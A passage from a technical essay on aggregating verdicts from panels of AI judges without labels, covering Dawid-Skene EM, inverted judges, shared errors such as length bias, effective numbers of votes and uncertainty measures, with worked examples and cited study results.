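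1. Start with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote.
2. Estimate π and each judge's confusion matrix as if the current labels were true.
3. Use those estimates to calculate qᵢ, the probability that item i is good, for every item.
4. Return to step 2, counting item i as qᵢ of a good item and 1 − qᵢ of a bad one. Stop when the estimates no longer change.

In step 2, a judge's sensitivity is the sum of qᵢ over the items it passed, divided by the sum of qᵢ over all items. Its specificity is the sum of 1 − qᵢ over the items it rejected, divided by the sum of 1 − qᵢ over all items. The new π is the average of qᵢ.

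The table shows what the algorithm does with the hypothetical panel when there are enough items to make chance variation negligible. Each judge's sensitivity and specificity stay equal throughout, so a single accuracy figure describes each judge.

| Round | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from the majority vote) | 78.5% | 83.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 74.1% | 80.7% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 73.4% | 79.8% | 35.8% |
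| 5 | 74.7% | 77.3% | 29.9% |
| 7 | 76.5% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| 10 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 25.3% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 70% | 25% |

The first row shows why checking how often each judge agrees with the majority isn't enough. The inverted judge agrees with the majority 56.5% of the time and so looks slightly better than chance, partly because its own vote helps decide the majority. The second judge also looks better than the first.

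EM corrects both mistakes. After one round of reweighting, the third judge's estimated accuracy drops below 50%, and by the seventh round the first judge's estimate is higher than the second's. The labels improve faster than the accuracy estimates. The majority vote is right on 65.5% of items, and the labels calculated from the third row are already right on 84.5%, the best any rule can do with these votes. The accuracy estimates take about 20 rounds to come within half a percentage point of the true values, consistent with Dawid and Skene's description of EM as "slow but sure".

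Every round of EM increases the likelihood, but EM can stop at a set of values that small changes can't improve, even when a better set exists. Parisi and colleagues found that starting EM from their spectral weights gave better results than starting from the majority vote.

Beta priors are as useful here as they are with labelled data, because EM can never revise an infinite weight.

Two judges are too few for the Dawid-Skene model, even with unlimited data. The model has five unknowns for two judges, but the frequencies of the four possible vote patterns add up to 1, so only three are independent. With three judges, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

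People sometimes use the model with two judges anyway. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language models that classified code comments. The study set the starting values from 400 human labels and used priors that favoured correct verdicts. With two judges, many different sets of error rates fit the votes equally well, so the starting values and priors must have determined much of the answer. Keeping the human labels fixed throughout the calculation would be safer than using them only at the start.

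### What settles the sign

The Dawid-Skene model has the same ambiguity as the three correlations. If we swap the labels "good" and "bad", the share of good items becomes 1 − π, each judge's sensitivity becomes 1 minus its old specificity, and its specificity becomes 1 minus its old sensitivity. Every J changes sign, but the probability of the votes stays the same. Both versions therefore fit the votes equally well, and we need outside information to choose between them.

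The usual assumption is that most judges are better than chance. If this is false, every label comes out reversed. Suppose the second judge in the hypothetical panel were right 30% of the time instead of 70%. Two of the three judges would then be wrong more often than right, and the majority vote would be right on 39.5% of items. EM would start from those labels and estimate the judges' accuracies as 20%, 70% and 75%. Its labels would be right on only 15.5% of items, much worse than the majority vote.

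Most of the top reward models in *RM-Bench* did worse than chance on pairs where the wrong answer was better styled. Fitting a latent-truth model to those pairs alone, assuming that most of the judges were better than chance, would probably produce labels that favour the wrong answers. The assumption has to hold for the items being labelled, and a good average on other items doesn't guarantee that.

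Starting EM from the majority vote can fail even when most judges are better than chance. If three judges are right 55% of the time and two are right 10% of the time, the majority vote is right on only 25% of items because the two inverted judges are so consistently wrong. EM would start close to the reversed solution and probably stay there. Choosing the sign that makes most of the spectral weights positive would give the right answer, if there were enough items to estimate the weak judges' weights.

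One trusted judge is enough to work out which judges on the panel are better than chance and which are worse. It doesn't have to be very accurate, but it must be better than chance on these items. Judges that correlate positively with it are then also better than chance, and those that correlate negatively are worse.

Knowing roughly what share of items are good can also determine the sign, if that share is far from one half. For the student feedback data, the reversed solution would mean that only 7.5% of the comments were valid, which anyone familiar with the data would reject.

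A prior that makes inversion unlikely builds the same kind of background knowledge into the calculation, making one solution more probable than its mirror image. But the prior is still an assumption, and if most of the judges are inverted, it will favour the wrong solution.

The most reliable method is to label some anchor items. Very few are needed because there are only two solutions to choose between. In the hypothetical panel, the model's labels are right on 84.5% of items under one solution and 15.5% under the other. Choosing the solution that matches more of the anchor items would be wrong about 3% of the time with five items and about 0.3% of the time with eleven. By comparison, showing that a single judge is slightly inverted can take hundreds of labels.

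Using only a handful of anchors works only if the judges' verdicts are conditionally independent, because the model estimates everything except the sign from unlabelled verdicts. If judges share errors, the model can group the judges wrongly, and so few anchors won't reveal the mistake. The anchors also have to be typical of the items the panel grades. If they are so easy that every judge gets them right, the sign will be correct for easy items but could be wrong for the rest.

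### How other models treat inverted judges

Researchers have developed many variants of the Dawid-Skene model, mostly for combining labels from people hired online. Only some of these variants can represent an inverted judge.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues allow for one explicitly in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). Their model, GLAD, gives each judge an ability α and each item an easiness β, which is always positive. The probability that the judge is right is

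1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

A judge with α = 0 is guessing. A judge with negative α is wrong more often than right, so GLAD counts its votes in reverse. The prior for α is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which gives each judge about a 16% chance of having a negative α. If the true labels of some items are known, GLAD can hold them fixed while it estimates everything else.

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiling faces. Twenty online workers judged whether each smile showed genuine enjoyment, and two certified experts supplied the true labels. GLAD matched the experts on 78.1% of the photographs and the majority vote on 71.9%. When the researchers added up to 750 labels from artificial judges that tended to give the opposite of the truth, the majority vote's accuracy fell steeply, while GLAD reversed those labels and lost much less accuracy.

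They also report that GLAD gave nearly the same accuracy from 50 random starting points. But they drew all the starting abilities from between 0 and 4, so no run began with an inverted judge. The test shows that the algorithm is stable when it starts on that side of the sign ambiguity, but they didn't test the other side.

GLAD probably models inversion the wrong way for most AI judges. In GLAD, a judge with negative α does worst on the easiest items and approaches 50% accuracy on the hardest. Many reward models in *RM-Bench* had the opposite pattern, doing well on easier pairs and falling below 50% on harder ones. GLAD can't represent this, because difficulty can lower a good judge's accuracy toward 50% but never below it.

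CrowdBT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, works with comparisons of two items. Each item has a score, and a perfectly reliable rater prefers item i to item j with probability

Pᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models. CrowdBT adds a reliability η for each rater, who prefers item i over item j with probability η × Pᵢⱼ + (1 − η) × (1 − Pᵢⱼ). A rater with η = 0.5 picks at random, and one with η close to 0 usually picks the worse item. If item i's score is 1 higher than item j's, a rater with η = 0.8 picks item i 64% of the time and one with η = 0.2 picks it 36% of the time.

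CrowdBT can estimate a rater's reliability even if no one else judged the same pairs, because the scores connect all the comparisons. For example, if other raters preferred A to C and C to B, that is some evidence that a rater who prefers A to B is reliable. The sign ambiguity remains, because replacing every η by 1 − η and reversing the sign of every score gives the same probabilities but reverses the ranking.

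MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, treats bad judges as spammers. It assumes that, on each item, a judge gives the true label with probability θ and otherwise picks a label at random from a distribution specific to that judge. For pass-or-reject verdicts, this makes J equal to θ. Because θ is a probability, J can't be negative, so the closest MACE can come to representing an inverted judge is one with θ = 0, whose votes have no effect.

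In practice this means removing inverted judges without reversing them, which is cautious but loses information. On the hypothetical panel, ignoring the third judge leaves only the agreement between the other two, which isn't enough to show which is better. MACE also has to identify the spammers. If most of the panel were inverted in the same way, it would treat their shared verdict as the truth and discount the good judges.

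### A simulation with independent judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested Dawid-Skene weights on simulated panels that satisfy the independence assumption. They estimated the judges' sensitivities and specificities by EM, with Beta priors and no labels. Each panel had six judges and graded 200 items, and the results are averages over 20 trials. The table gives the judges' J values, calculated from the published rates.

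| Panel | J of the six judges | Majority vote | EM weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong judges | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 2 | −0.40, 0.07, 0.29, 0.26, 0.37, 0.00 | 59.7% | 72.6% |
| 3 | 0.06, 0.20, −0.26, 0.10, 0.07, 0.03 | 52.0% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 0.30, 0.22, 0.69, 0.61, 0.44, 0.63 | 91.7% | 93.0% |

The EM weights helped most on the second and third panels, which each contain an inverted judge. When all the judges were good, there was little room for improvement.

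To see how much of the possible gain EM captured, we can compare it with a rule that knows every judge's true error rates. If half the items are good (an assumption that reproduces the majority vote's scores to within about a point), that rule would be right 76.0% of the time on the second panel and 65.4% on the third. If it ignored the inverted judge, it would be right 72.2% and 61.2% of the time, which is about how well EM did without labels.

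The result for the third panel is doubtful, though. Its judges are so weak that the largest expected covariance between any two is about 0.05 in size, roughly the same as the random noise with 200 items, so the votes could hardly have revealed which judge was inverted. Balasubramanian and colleagues say they tuned their settings by hand for the best performance, which requires knowing the true labels, so their choice of priors probably contributed a lot to the result. The second panel is better evidence because its inverted judge has covariances of up to 0.15 with the others.

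The gains were smaller with real judges, a panel of six language models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Compared with a majority vote, the same kind of weights raised accuracy from 80% to 82% on judging whether a passage answers a question, from 69% to 72% on identifying toxic comments, and from 60% to 61% on judging the accuracy of news summaries. These models don't satisfy the independence assumption, and none of them is known to be inverted on these tasks.

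### Surprisingly popular answers

The methods so far all need many items to estimate how reliable each judge is. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that works on a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is the large city they have heard of, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the actual world, and 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People don't know which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

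Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would be split fairly evenly.

The rule can overturn a wrong majority, but this doesn't show that it solves the problem of inverted judges, because the Philadelphia voters aren't inverted. They say yes 90% of the time when yes is right and 60% when it is wrong, which gives them a J of 0.30. They are one-sided judges, like the language models that pass nearly every comment. Their predictions help locate the right threshold for a "yes" verdict, much as a confusion matrix would.

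The rule fails when voters are inverted. Suppose 60% of voters say yes when yes is right and 90% say yes when it is wrong. If the right answer is no, 90% will vote yes. The predictions will again be between 60% and 90%, so "yes" will be surprisingly popular and the rule will pick it. The rule therefore works only if voters are better than chance, meaning they have a positive J, though most of them can still be wrong on the question.

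### Adapting the rule to language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to panels of language models in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They run the panel on many questions and measure how often model i gives a particular answer when model j gives another. They use these frequencies, which can be calculated without labels, instead of asking the models to predict one another's answers.

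They assume that the models' errors are conditionally independent and that no model is worse than random guessing. They shuffle the answer options so that each is equally likely to be correct. Under these conditions, they prove that the surprisingly popular rule gives the correct answer a smaller expected lead than majority voting does. Their alternative, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), therefore uses, for each model, the prediction that would have followed from the opposite answer. They prove that ISP's expected lead is at least as large as that of majority voting.

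With two options, both rules reduce to a weighted vote. A model's weight is 1 minus its average correlation with the other models under the original rule, and 1 plus that average under ISP. Accurate models tend to have higher correlations with the rest of the panel, so the original rule gives them less weight and ISP gives them more. Shuffling the options removes the kind of one-sidedness that misled the Philadelphia voters, so the original rule has no such bias to correct here.

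Ai and colleagues also estimate each model's accuracy and convert it into the log-odds weight, or its equivalent when there are more than two options. One version, OW-L, finds the accuracies that best explain the observed agreement between models, much like the calculation with three correlations. The other, OW-I, treats the ISP answers as correct and counts how often each model matches them, like one round of EM with a different starting point.

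The tests used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, which are all now well behind the best models. UltraFeedback consists of choices between two answers, and MMLU is an exam with four options per question. The ARMMAN task is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health.

| Data set | Majority vote | ISP | OW-L and OW-I | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
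| UltraFeedback | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The gains over the majority vote are small but consistent. Across 48 combinations of models and data sets, OW-L beat it in 47, and ISP and OW-I each beat it in 46. However, the best single model still did better than every combination on MMLU. (Nobody could have known which model that was without labels.)

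Majority voting is at a disadvantage with an even number of judges because it has to break ties at random. With two options and four positively correlated models, ISP can change the result only when the vote splits two to two, because any three models have a combined weight of more than 3 and the fourth model's weight can't exceed 2. ISP's gains on UltraFeedback and ARMMAN therefore probably come from breaking ties better, and adding a fifth model might have had a similar effect.

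The gains were larger on a difficult subset of MMLU, the questions on which at least two models had chosen the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of these questions, ISP on 18.7%, and the two methods with estimated accuracies on 24.8%. This suggests that the weights can still help when the models' errors are not independent, although most answers were still wrong.

None of this shows how to handle inverted judges. Ai and colleagues recommend excluding any model that is worse than chance, but they don't explain how to identify one without labels. ISP can't reverse a vote, because a correlation is never below −1 and its weights are therefore never negative. On the hypothetical panel with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 25%, the ISP weights would be 0.97, 1.02 and 0.75. Any two of these outweigh the third, so ISP would decide as the majority vote does and be right 65.5% of the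 time. OW-I would raise this to 70.0%, whereas running EM to the end gives 84.5%.

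## How shared errors make good judges look inverted

A latent-truth model fits one hidden variable to explain the judges' agreements and disagreements, and its user treats that variable as the true label. If several judges closely follow another feature, such as answer length, that feature can explain the votes better than the truth does. The model then scores all the judges by how well their votes track length, so judges that track the truth can appear worse than chance.

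### Five judges, three of which follow length

In an imaginary panel, five judges each choose which of two answers is better. Three of them pick the longer answer 95% of the time and make their exceptions at random. The longer answer is better in only 40% of pairs, so each of these length judges is right 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 41% of the time. The other two judges are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of length and of each other.

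As before, votes are +1 or −1, and the first answer is the better one in half the pairs. A length judge has a strength of 0.9 as a guide to length, a good judge has a strength of 0.6 as a guide to the truth, and length has a strength of −0.2 as a guide to the truth. Multiplying these gives the correlations between votes:

- two length judges: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- two good judges: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- one of each: 0.9 × (−0.2) × 0.6 = −0.108

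When each judge is equally accurate on both classes, the Dawid-Skene model is a one-factor model, meaning it has a single hidden variable. It must fit all ten correlations using one strength per judge. The three correlations of 0.81 are by far the largest, so the best fit gives each length judge a strength of about 0.9. To match the correlation of −0.108 between the groups, each good judge then needs a strength of −0.108/0.9 = −0.12. These strengths correspond to accuracies of 95% for the length judges and 44% for the good judges.

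The table shows this case next to a milder one, in which the longer answer is the better one in 55% of pairs.

| | Length right 40% of the time | Length right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Length judge, true accuracy | 41% | 54.5% |
| Length judge, model's estimate | 95% | 95% |
| Good judge, true accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Good judge, model's estimate | 44% | 53% |
| Labels from a majority vote of all five | 45.3% right | 58.8% right |
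| Labels from the model | 40.1% right | 54.9% right |
| Labels from the best possible rule | 83.2% right | 81.6% right |

In the first case, the model reverses both good judges. The reversal does little damage because their log-odds weights are only −0.24 each, compared with 2.94 for each length judge. Most of the damage comes from trusting the length judges, whose majority decides every pair. The best rule would follow the good judges when they agree and choose the opposite of the length judges' majority when the good judges disagree.

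All three length judges agree on 86% of pairs. On those pairs, the model gives their choice a probability above 99.9%, but the choice is right 40% of the time.

In the milder case, every judge is better than chance and the model gives them all positive weights. But each good judge's weight is only 0.12, so the good judges never change a decision. An analyst who looked only for negative weights would miss this.

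Starting EM from the true accuracies doesn't help in the first case, because it moves away from them. After three rounds, it estimates accuracy at about 15% for each length judge and about 66% for each good judge, and it ends at 5% and 56%. This is the same wrong solution with the signs reversed. EM now picks the shorter answer, so its labels are right on 59.9% of pairs.

So fixing the sign isn't enough, because neither version of the solution is close to what the two good judges could achieve alone. Choosing the better version is also harder than on the panel with independent errors, where eleven anchor items gave the wrong sign about 0.3% of the time. Here, eleven anchor items would give the wrong sign about 25% of the time, because the two versions are right on 40% and 60% of pairs instead of 15.5% and 84.5%.

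This can happen even if the length judges are less consistent. If they picked the longer answer only 81% of the time, the correlation between two of them would be 0.38, hardly more than the 0.36 between the good judges. The model would still estimate the good judges' accuracy at about 43%, because there are three length judges and only two good ones.

### Comparing the model with the votes

The fitted model makes predictions that anyone can check without labels. In the first case, it predicts a correlation of (−0.12) × (−0.12), or about 0.01, between the two good judges' votes, but the observed correlation is 0.36. Equivalently, it predicts that they will agree on 51% of pairs, but they agree on 68%.

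The residual correlation is the observed correlation minus the predicted one. If the judges' errors are conditionally independent, it should be near zero for every pair. With 100 items, the correlation between two unrelated judges varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a residual of 0.35 would be easy to detect. Larger panels have more pairs to check (36 for nine judges), and a few moderately large residuals will occur by chance. Simulating votes from the fitted model shows how large the biggest residual usually gets when the model is correct.

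When classes are unbalanced or errors are one-sided, the same check works with covariances. The model then predicts a covariance of Jᵢ × Jⱼ × (1 − b²) for each pair, where b is again the share of good items minus the share of bad ones.

This check needs at least four judges, and preferably more. With only three, the Dawid-Skene model has as many unknowns as frequencies to match, so it will usually fit the votes perfectly even if its assumptions are wrong.

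In the example, the model matches nine of the ten correlations almost exactly and fits only the correlation between the two good judges badly. An analyst could easily misread this test result as a sign that those two share errors and drop one of them, when they are the only two judges on the panel whose agreement reflects the truth.

### Why the votes can't show which group is right

In a second hypothetical panel, three judges are right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The other two pick the answer with the more formal tone 80% of the time, and the more formal answer is the better one in 40% of pairs. The correlations are again 0.81 within the first group, 0.36 within the second and −0.108 between the groups.

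Every pattern of votes is exactly as likely on this panel as on the one with length judges. The panels differ only in which hidden feature is the truth, and that doesn't affect the votes. On this panel, the first three judges really are 95% accurate and the other two are right 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time, so the estimates that were badly wrong for the panel with length judges are correct here.

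The residual of 0.35 is therefore evidence that one hidden variable isn't enough, but it can't show whether the extra variable is the truth or a shared bias. More votes or more judges of the same two kinds won't resolve this, since they would only make the two groups easier to see. A model with a second hidden variable would fit the votes on both panels perfectly, but someone would still have to specify which variable is the truth.

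A few labels would usually be enough to tell good judges from inverted ones. On twenty labelled pairs, a good judge from the first panel should get about 16 right and a length judge about 8. This tests each judge directly, instead of using the labels to choose between two versions of a solution that may both be wrong.

Medical statisticians met this problem earlier, when estimating the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a gold standard, meaning a reliable way to find out who has the disease. Two tests that react to the same harmless substance will give false positives for the same patients, just as two judges can both overrate the same long answer. Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed in a 2004 article in *Biometrics* that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and disease prevalence can be biased if the model assumes the wrong dependence between tests. They warned that with only a few tests,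 models with different dependence structures may fit the data about equally well, so comparing their fit won't show which is right.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels because they involve contradictions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The fraction of claim pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

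Fifteen open-weight models were tested on five data sets. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false.

However, the method misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. The length judges, for example, always choose the longer answer, in either order, and reject the claim that the shorter one is better, so they never contradict themselves.

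### How many independent votes a panel is worth

With labels, it is possible to measure shared errors directly. For each judge, one records whether each verdict was right or wrong and then calculates the correlation φ between the errors of every pair of judges. Kohli summarizes the results as an effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄),

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation. The formula comes from survey sampling. If k equally noisy measurements all have a correlation of φ̄ with one another, their average is as noisy as the average of n_eff independent ones. With φ̄ = 0 the panel is worth k votes, and with φ̄ = 1 it is worth one.

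Kohli's nine judges came from seven companies and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The true label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

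All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong.

The panel's answers on these 51 items weren't all clear mistakes. On average, 35% of the people had also chosen the panel's wrong answer, and 36 of the items came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most. But in just over half of the errors, the panel wrongly called something a contradiction, although only 16.5% of all the items were true contradictions. This looks like a weaker version of the shared habit in the five-judge example.

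The Dawid-Skene model didn't help. Its labels were right on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On three other data sets, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. On one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time, but the Dawid-Skene labels were right only 77.6% of the time, almost the same as the majority vote. Dawid-Skene evidently gave the best judge too little weight, as in the milder version of the example. Kohli doesn't report a case in which it reversed a good judge.

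The effective number of votes measures how much the judges repeat one another, but not whether their shared judgments are correct. In the five-judge panel where length is right 40% of the time, only the three pairs of length judges have correlated errors, so the average error correlation is 0.24. That gives 2.5 effective votes, slightly more than Kohli's panel had, but a majority vote of the five judges is right on only 45.3% of pairs.

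The number of useful votes also depends on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues calculated it in several ways for the same 32 judges on three data sets. Counting verdicts as right or wrong gave 2.0 to 2.2 votes. Comparing the panel's split of votes with the split among people showed that the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people. A measure of how varied the errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5, but this shouldn't be taken as the number of useful votes, because more varied errors don't always make the panel's average more accurate.

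A panel can be useful even if it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product data for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations, some of which were the same model with different prompts, were worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel did better than any individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best individual model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when several models were wrong, on average 87% of those models picked the same wrong answer.

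### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Developers often choose judges from different companies in the hope that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this, covering the answers of more than 350 models. On a set of exam questions with four options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

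Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. But accurate models also made more similar errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public information connecting the two. A latent-truth model would estimate that both models in such a pair are highly reliable.

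Their measure doesn't carry over directly to pass-or-reject verdicts. With only two options, two judges that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same items. Kim and colleagues also studied judging, using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

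That study used old models, but newer results are similar. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. In *SynthAVE*, company mattered more, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them.

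Gorbett and colleagues explain why mixing families helps so little. If two judges wrongly accept bad items at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of bad items that both accept is

p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. Suppose both judges accept 20% of bad items. They then both accept the same bad item 9.8% of the time if φ = 0.36 and 8.2% of the time if φ = 0.26. Replacing one judge with a less accurate judge from another family could easily cancel that reduction.

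This is roughly what happened in their experiments, where they read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) compared AI peer reviewers with human ones, using eight models from different families to review 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. Together, the eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. They also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had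 raised. The team tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both made the reviewers independent and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate test, nine models decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human reviews.

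These figures measure agreement with people, and conference reviewers can be wrong too. If human reviewers share a preference that the models lack, the models' departures from it will look like shared errors. Essay grading may be an example. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), human graders' scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, while the median model's scores had a correlation of 0.42. The models all departed from the human graders in the same direction, but this time their scores were less correlated with length. That is a shared error only if longer essays deserved their higher scores.

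Faulty answer keys can also make good judges look inverted. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. In some cases where all or nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, the test itself was flawed. When a whole panel contradicts the label on an item, it is worth having someone reread that item before counting it as a shared error.

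### Shared errors or just hard items?

Judges can also fail together because some items are hard. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time on easy items and 55% of the time on hard ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. If half the items are hard, their errors have a correlation of 0.21.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that difficulty explains most of the overlap. Across 27,842 items, the median chance-corrected agreement between models was 0.498. Adjusting for each item's difficulty left a median correlation of −0.018. Kohli, by contrast, estimated that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent voting, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items.

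The two studies measured difficulty differently, which probably accounts for much of their disagreement. Kohli called an item hard if people disagreed about it. Zinner used an item-response model, which infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If the same feature misleads every model, an item-response model will classify the item as very hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the shared error along with the real difficulty. In the five-judge example, every pair with a long wrong answer would be hard for the three length judges but no harder than any other pair for the good judges.

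Conditional independence fails whether judges share errors because items are difficult or because a feature misleads them, so unanimous verdicts are less reliable than the Dawid-Skene model estimates. Difficulty that only pushes judges towards guessing makes the model overconfident, but a misleading feature can make it reverse the votes of the judges that are right.

### Flagging errors when every judge agrees

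Someone using a panel might hope to catch these errors by sending doubtful items to a person. The simplest measure of doubt is vote entropy, which is highest when the votes split evenly and zero when they are unanimous. Another measure is the uncertainty in the Dawid-Skene model's probability for each item.

Neither vote entropy nor the Dawid-Skene probability can pick out the wrong verdicts among the unanimous ones. Vote entropy is zero for all of them. The Dawid-Skene probability depends only on who voted for what, so every item that all the judges pass gets the same probability. The problem is worse in the five-judge example, because the model is most confident on the pairs where the three length judges agree.

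*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tested both measures on five benchmarks, along with two other measures that use the probabilities each judge assigns to its possible verdicts. Average-probability entropy measures how close the panel's average probability is to 50%. SCUR, the method the paper proposes, combines three warning signs: a panel that is close to undecided, judges whose probabilities differ from what the other judges' answers would predict, and verdicts that change when the answers are swapped or the grading instructions are rewritten. The table shows the majority vote's error rate on all items, then on the half that each measure rated safest.

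| Benchmark | All items | Vote entropy | Dawid-Skene | Average-probability entropy | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 31.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

All the measures help, so disagreement is a useful warning sign even when judges share errors. But many errors remain in the half that looks safest. On Chatbot Arena, whose labels are people's preferences, SCUR still leaves almost one verdict in five wrong. On HaluEval, nearly all of SCUR's advantage over the vote-based measures comes from using probabilities, since the simple average does almost as well. The results for LLMBar and LLMEval² rest on only 83 and 40 test items, so small differences there mean little.

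SCUR also did best on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. It kept its advantage among items with identical votes, which vote entropy and the Dawid-Skene model can't distinguish. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge preferred the first answer but the label favoured the second. The judges' probabilities were unremarkable, but changing the order of the answers shifted them more than on almost any other item, which was enough to flag the item for review.

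This works only if the test changes whatever is misleading the judges. Swapping the answers exposes a preference for the first position, but three judges that favor long answers will pick the longer one in both orders and look stable. SCUR's underlying model also measures each judge against the panel's shared preference, which in the five-judge example is a preference for length. To expose that bias, someone would have to change the length, for example by padding the shorter answer without adding content, and check whether the verdicts change too.

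## Combining judges that make the same mistakes

An analyst who knows which judges share errors can correct for the overlap instead of trusting the panel less. The correction can produce negative weights, but a negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is inverted. A judge whose verdicts correlate positively with the truth can still get one because its errors overlap with those of a better judge.

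### Subtracting a judge that follows the truth

Imagine a precise judge and a noisy judge that both give numerical scores. Each score is the true quality of the answer, q, plus an error that is zero on average:

s₁ = q + e₁ and s₂ = q + e₂.

The precise judge's errors have a variance of 1 and the noisy judge's have a variance of 4, so the noisy judge's errors are typically twice as large. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, their covariance is c = 2ρ.

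Let w be the weight on the noisy judge and 1 − w the weight on the precise one. The weights add up to 1, so the combined score is still right on average. The variance of its error is

(1 − w)² + 4w² + 2w(1 − w)c,

and setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (1 − c) / (5 − 2c).

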